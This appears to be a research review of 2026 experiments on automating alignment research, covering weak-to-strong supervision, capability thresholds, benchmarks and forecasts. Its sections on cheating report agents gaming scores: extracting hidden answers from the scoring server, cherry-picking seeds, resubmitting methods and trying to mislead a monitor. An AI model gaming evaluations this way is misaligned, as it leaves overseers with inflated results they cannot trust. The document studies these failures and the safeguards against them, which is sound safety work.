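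For harder problems, Leike hopes researchers will only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it well. This is a more modest goal than aligning superintelligence directly. Researchers could understand the AI's work because it would be in their own field. If people can solve the problem, this AI could too, with far more labour available. Bowkis and colleagues might reply that experts can understand an argument and still misjudge it, especially if everyone in the field makes the same mistake.

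Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its oversight research focused on them for much of 2025, and he doesn't know why. The team's best guess is that its example tasks didn't benefit from reasoning. But he argues that researchers have found ways to measure much of alignment research, which therefore doesn't need such progress. Where they haven't, they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and repair it until it is hard to exploit. Agents could also make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results.

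By early 2026, Claude was already writing nearly all the research code at Anthropic, and the alignment team spent only a small part of its time on decisions that depend on research taste. But a decision that takes an hour can determine whether months of work are useful. A reader's comment under the post adds that judgement is needed throughout the work. Even an agent writing code has to decide what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting, and nobody can double-check all of those choices.

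### Measuring weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that numerically measured progress on a central alignment problem: people may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a strong one. They want the strong model to use what it already knows to outperform the weak one.

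Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, a model reads two chat replies and predicts which one people preferred. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here *w* is the weak teacher's score, *s* is the strong student's score after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the ceiling, the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would score 79.4%.

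Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The best reached a PGR of 0.23 on test data that the models had not trained on. The team then gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. The agents chose their own experiments, shared results and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

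After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The agents found many different methods. One kept only the half of the training examples whose teacher labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and reached 0.75. Another compared the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions, corrected the labels that were probably wrong, and reached 0.78. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

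Giving the agents different starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because it stopped them from running a quick test before committing to a long experiment.

The agents had much more time than the two people and were free to invent new methods, while the people were tuning existing ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. But the price of $18,000 was low. It would buy 120 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study.

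### How the agents cheated

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher.
- On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to learn this from the teacher. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.
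- Agents tried many random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. They kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.
- They extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

In a test with 1,000 questions, changing one answer from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to confirm that the new answer is correct. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

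The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep their best result, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

A fairer test applies each method to data that the agents didn't use to develop it. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming result was still about twice the human one. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

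### The production test

Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the range of random variation.

The method relied on the student's own judgments about which reply was better. On the production data, these judgments were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited them too simply, by making the model choose A or B without reasoning first. They tested only one method, so the result doesn't rule out the others, but it fits their broader finding that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are working with.

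Optimists think the experiment shows that agents can make rapid progress on an open alignment problem once someone finds a good way to score it. Anthropic also hopes that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, which researchers could then use to train agents on fuzzier work, such as planning a research project.

Pessimists can point out that the researchers needed correct answers to calculate the PGR. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so they will have to trust a method that worked on other problems. The experiment's results were weakest at this step, when the researchers moved a method to a new subject or a production model. Anthropic itself describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation and doesn't regard the agents as general-purpose alignment scientists.

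### Ten measurable alignment failures

The closest thing to a replication came from an overlapping team in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

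Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the agents had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 60%, while the geometric mean is zero.

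The researchers also added safeguards in response to the earlier cheating. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Before training, they had to describe each method in a short paper, which they could not change after seeing the results. One monitoring agent checked the code against the rules, and another checked it against the paper.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The leading method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided.

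Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%. Comparing against the human average overstates the agents' lead, because Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

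The team started the agents from a human idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The agents did about equally well either way, so they may need little guidance from experienced researchers about where to begin on problems with good benchmarks.

In a more realistic test from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This looks much better than April's result on Sonnet 4, but the tasks were different. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement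 would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, which made them easier to catch, but a future model might not write it down.

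### Who designs the measures?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) suggests that designing evaluations isn't the easier job, so this shift may not be good news. Researchers usually design measures and run experiments as parts of one project, but Cotton-Barratt groups designing measures with conceptual research, because no reliable signal shows whether a new measure is good.

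Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate the experimental part of alignment research largely as a by-product of automating capabilities research, since both need the same skills. Extra effort to speed up that part is then a low priority. Helping people decide what to measure becomes more valuable, because agents will soon be able to run many experiments on whatever measures they are given.

Agents were still weak at this work in late 2026. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents that create benchmarks, and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also introduced HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate reward hacking. Current agents couldn't do this well enough, which makes them a poor choice for designing measures to prevent reward hacking.

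Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, very rare or too minor in today's models to have been measured. Agents then have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the records of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. They also want software that can turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

A good measure may still take a long time to give a result. In 48 hours, an agent has time for at most 96 training runs of 30 minutes. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a project for two days, the agent could observe it only once in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. This would be true even if every alignment failure had an accurate test.

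### Training AI to do fuzzy research

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy research that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on a related task that is easier to check and hope the skill transfers. Agents could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, an agent could become excellent at predicting their results without learning what makes a model honest.

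The other is scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim, and a person only has to judge the single point that decides the argument. This works best if the argument has clear steps. A safety assessment may depend on dozens of uncertain results that share assumptions, and existing methods can't combine those well.

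Carlsmith is more optimistic because researchers can test oversight methods experimentally. They could check whether physicists from other fields can use an AI to reach recent string theory results that the AI has never seen. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a method helps people find them. If agents become good at experimental alignment research, they could run many such tests and help automate conceptual research too.

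Commercial pressure should also help, since companies want AI to do biology and business planning, where good work is hard to recognise. But Carlsmith warns that the solutions could come too late if developers automate capabilities research first. A mistake in a safety assessment could also do much more damage than a failed business plan.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, with tasks that only experts can judge, so the two sides largely agree on what to try next. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), scalable oversight methods have shown progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

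## The predicted order compared with events since 2024

If verifiability alone set the order, models would become dangerous at hacking before they became dangerous in biology, because a program can check an attack on a computer in seconds, while an experiment on living cells may take weeks. Safety announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide a way to test this, because each company has set capability thresholds and announces when a model has reached one or when it can no longer rule that out.

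### Declared thresholds

The table gives some of the earliest announcements, along with OpenAI's later ones on cybersecurity. High and Critical are levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google uses an alert level, which is lower than its threshold, to warn that a model may soon reach the threshold.

| Date | Developer and model | Subject | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out the threshold |
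| By June 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Reached the alert level |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology and chemistry | Reached the alert level |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical |
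| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Reached Critical |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI, no single model | AI research | Reached its goal of an "automated research intern" |

The last row lists a company goal, not a capability threshold. Developers also set their thresholds at different levels, so the dates are an imperfect measure of which ability arrived first.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology almost seven months before it did so in cybersecurity. GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised for programming, is the hardest case to explain by verifiability. Developers had trained it heavily on checkable work, but when OpenAI released it in December 2025, the company treated it as High in biology, the subject with the worst checks, and not in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

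The other two companies' dates give less support to this order. Google's early warning for cybersecurity came slightly before its warning for biology. Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold in 2025, so its dates can't settle the question.

Part of the explanation is that the thresholds require different things. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. In cybersecurity, it must remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-protected target. Good advice could be enough for the biology threshold, while the cybersecurity threshold requires the model to do the work itself. Models get much of their biological knowledge from pretraining, so they could reach the biology threshold without practising in a laboratory.

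The dates also depend on how easily a developer can rule a danger out. OpenAI can let a model try to break into a test machine, but it can't ask a beginner to make a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was adding safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic was similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4. The difficulty of testing should slow training in biology, but it can also lead a developer to declare a possible danger sooner. Caution can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI was also cautious when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

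Hacking started later but improved quickly. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in under seven months. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it cited the earlier transition in biology, where its models had approached High in June 2025. Pretraining may have given models a high starting level in biology, while practice against reliable checks may have helped them improve faster at hacking. But the levels aren't evenly spaced, and Critical in biology requires far more than giving a novice good advice.

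The dates are therefore evidence against verifiability as a complete explanation and fit the view that pretraining matters. They provide little evidence about transfer. GPT-5.2-Codex might have become more useful in biology because training on code improved its reasoning, or it might have retained knowledge already present in GPT-5.2.

### GDPx and safety classifiers

A benchmark that covers several subjects might avoid the problem of unequal thresholds. The research firm SemiAnalysis published one in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe tests in eleven fields they consider economically important, including cybersecurity, biology, alignment, software, law and AI research. The best model scored 12% overall.

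The results don't show which abilities came first, partly because some models run behind safety classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. A model that would solve 20% of the cybersecurity tasks would score 8% if its classifier blocked 60% of the tasks at random. The score would be even lower if the classifier was more likely to block attempts that would have succeeded, which is plausible because a working attack looks more dangerous than a failed one.

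Kan and colleagues warn that classifiers lower the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The classifiers affect cybersecurity, biology and alignment, three of the eleven fields. If the fields had equal weight and a classifier blocked everything in those three, a model that scored 12% in the other eight would score 8.7% overall.

The effect is visible in the rankings by field. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity "by a meaningful margin", although Meta's models were well behind on the benchmark as a whole. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to weaker classifiers. These scores are useful to customers who want to know what a model will actually do, but much less useful for measuring the abilities that developers' thresholds cover.

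Kan and colleagues also calculated scores without the three affected fields. This makes the comparison between models fairer but leaves out the subjects where safety matters most. It would be better to test models with their classifiers turned off, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

Comparing GDPx scores across fields is difficult because test designers choose how hard to make the tasks, and GDPx is designed to use tasks that leading models usually fail. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law, which might reflect slow progress in those fields or just unusually difficult questions. GDPx will be more informative once it has scores for several generations of models on the same tasks, provided the classifiers haven't changed.

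### Research agents at OpenAI

Capabilities research is a better test of the three views than biology, because a single company assigns the same agents both tasks with clear results and tasks that depend on judgement about what to try next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates for work completed without human intervention were as follows:

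| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks grew faster in relative terms, by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 60% on routine tasks and 10% on difficult ones. If the routine share rose from 26% to 72%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Conversely, researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

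An agent that needs help can still be useful. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The report used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its figures miss some of the fuzziest work, where agents would probably do worse.

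The September report sorted agents' output by stage of research. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share, even though use of agents had grown at every stage. Output is a crude measure, since a plan may take one page and its code hundreds, but researchers' opinions were consistent with this finding. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

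### Why testable code scored so low

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. This appears to be the reverse of the predicted order, because programs can test code, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems to need some judgement.

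One reason may be that ordinary tests miss much of what matters in serving code. The code has to give correct answers, but it also has to be fast, use little memory and work with the rest of a large system. A fault may appear only when thousands of requests arrive at once. A realistic test could detect that, but it might occupy many expensive chips. Serving code may therefore be harder to verify in practice than a programming exercise.

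METR reports a similar effect in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents do worse on messy tasks, and they do worse when the whole result is judged than when a program scores it. Maintainers are also reluctant to merge code that passed its tests, which points to the same problem.

Agents can do well in this area when they have a single number to improve. *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* describes work on speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously improved the small model's training, and token generation became more than 15% more efficient. Success was easy to measure because the number of correct guesses and the speed are both available immediately.

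The two kinds of work also differ in difficulty. Monitoring often means looking for a few familiar signs of trouble. If nine out of ten checks find nothing wrong, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90% of the time, but it will miss every real problem. Experts have already worked extensively on OpenAI's serving software, so the remaining improvements may be hard to find. Greenblatt saw agents struggle for this reason on AI research problems that people had already optimised heavily.

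The 25% is therefore weak evidence against the importance of verifiability, and better evidence that some code is harder to check than other code. A useful follow-up would compare serving tasks of the same length with and without a realistic automatic test.

### METR's tests of judgement

In November 2026, METR made a more direct comparison by updating its time-horizon measurements with much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). On the long tasks, leading models could complete work that would take a person about a week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

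Two of the new tests had no simple check. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models judged the arguments worse than people did.

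However, models were improving at the first of these tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". This improvement is consistent with a delay. But METR had only a few judgement tasks, and moving up by a category or two is weak evidence of when a model will produce something researchers want to use.

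The time horizons are also uncertain because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's data is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task they can do.

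The investor and author Ramez Naam argues that even the trend is weak evidence about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's results gave about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

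Naam attributes some of this gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can score, which supports the view that verifiability matters. But some of the internal tasks may be impossible to do as instructed. If 15% are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make the horizon very short even for a capable model. Naam considers this objection in an addendum. The comparison would be more convincing if people had attempted the same internal tasks.

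### Pretraining loss as a target

Pretraining loss is among the clearest measures an AI researcher can try to improve. It records how well a base model predicts text that it didn't see in training. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. This quantity is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*.

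OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

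In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR. Across 13 OpenAI models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. A model starting at 0.76 would reach that range in about five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

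Loss is a good reward for an agent because it is graded and a developer can compute it without asking anyone's opinion. But testing an idea means training a model, which for a leading system takes enormous computing power. Agents can practise on small models, where an experiment may take minutes, but an improvement on a small model sometimes disappears on a large one, so someone still has to choose which ideas to test at full scale.

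Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in how models split text into tokens can distort the measure. If a new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the whole text equally well. OpenAI also used only a small amount of unseen text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

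The record still helps to separate the three views. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. During much of that period, reasoning models improved rapidly on questions with definite answers. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.2's gain over GPT-4o was far larger on the Olympiad questions than on the open-ended Research questions. This is roughly what one would expect from verifiability when pretraining stays about the same.

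Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and open-ended scores kept rising. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the Research questions. Better pretraining could explain the gain, but the Pro version also uses more computation, and OpenAI may have improved its rubric training.

If pretraining caused the gains in uncheckable work, checkable work could still have led to them. Agents would lower the pretraining loss, which can be measured, and the better base model would then have better judgement in subjects where nobody could train it directly. This would make it much harder to predict the order of capabilities from how easily each one can be checked. The loss does not predict the order either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels of loss.

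### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. OpenAI has similarly written that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

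The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because Erdil leaves a substantial chance of very fast progress and because the forecasts concern different milestones. AI could match the best AI researchers without being able to automate all work.

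Much depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, results can be measured and a system benefits from being able to try many ideas. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath shows how quickly a long-standing weakness can disappear. But a proof checker can determine in minutes whether a proof is valid, while testing an idea for pretraining may require an expensive experiment, and the result may still be ambiguous.

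Even mathematicians need to check a lot of AI work by hand. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A similar mistake in AI research might be harder to find, because a flawed experiment can still produce a plausible number.

Experiments also limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. If agents make a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

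$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If half of research time goes on experiments that agents can't shorten, research would only go twice as fast even if agents did the thinking instantly. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast overall. Agents might also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ones, but that requires the research judgement that OpenAI's staff found lacking.

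There is already some evidence that AI R&D is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal company information, found that progress on clearly defined benchmarks was 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders can't easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

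The assessment supports Patel's forecast more than Erdil's, but Patel's analogy with mathematics is strongest for benchmarks with clear goals. Stronger evidence would be AI choosing research directions that experienced researchers had overlooked and later found valuable. The pretraining insights that OpenAI's staff credited to Codex may be an early example.

### Observations that would separate the three views

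A developer could test all three views by changing one part of training at a time and giving the resulting models the same judgement tasks, such as METR's request to design a useful evaluation.

| Change | Keep the same | Improvement in judgement would support |
|---|---|---|
| More RLVR on mathematics and code | Base model and other training | Transfer |
| Base model with a lower loss | Later training | Pretraining |
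| New training with a reliable check on research decisions | Base model and total computing power | Verifiability |

Scorers would need to assess the results without knowing which model produced them. They should also use tasks not used in training, since the third model might otherwise learn only to satisfy its new check. If all three changes helped, the sizes of the gains would show which helped most for a given amount of computing power.

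People outside the companies can watch for less direct evidence. If OpenAI built a realistic simulation of its serving system and agents then became much more successful at serving code, while similar work without a simulation stayed difficult, that would support verifiability as the explanation. If success rose equally in both after a large fall in pretraining loss, better pretraining would be the more likely cause.

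The timing of automated laboratories matters in biology because they would let developers train models on large numbers of physical results. If models become much better at choosing experiments before that training is possible, most of the improvement must come from pretraining or transfer. If progress stalls until such laboratories are common and then speeds up, biology will have followed the path predicted from verifiability.

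Companies rarely publish what they spend on each subject, so investment has to be judged from other evidence. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI counted 77% more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires and to staff who moved into safety work, partly after the Hugging Face incident. If agents now improve faster at alignment research than at other work with equally poor checks, investment will have made a difference that verifiability can't explain.
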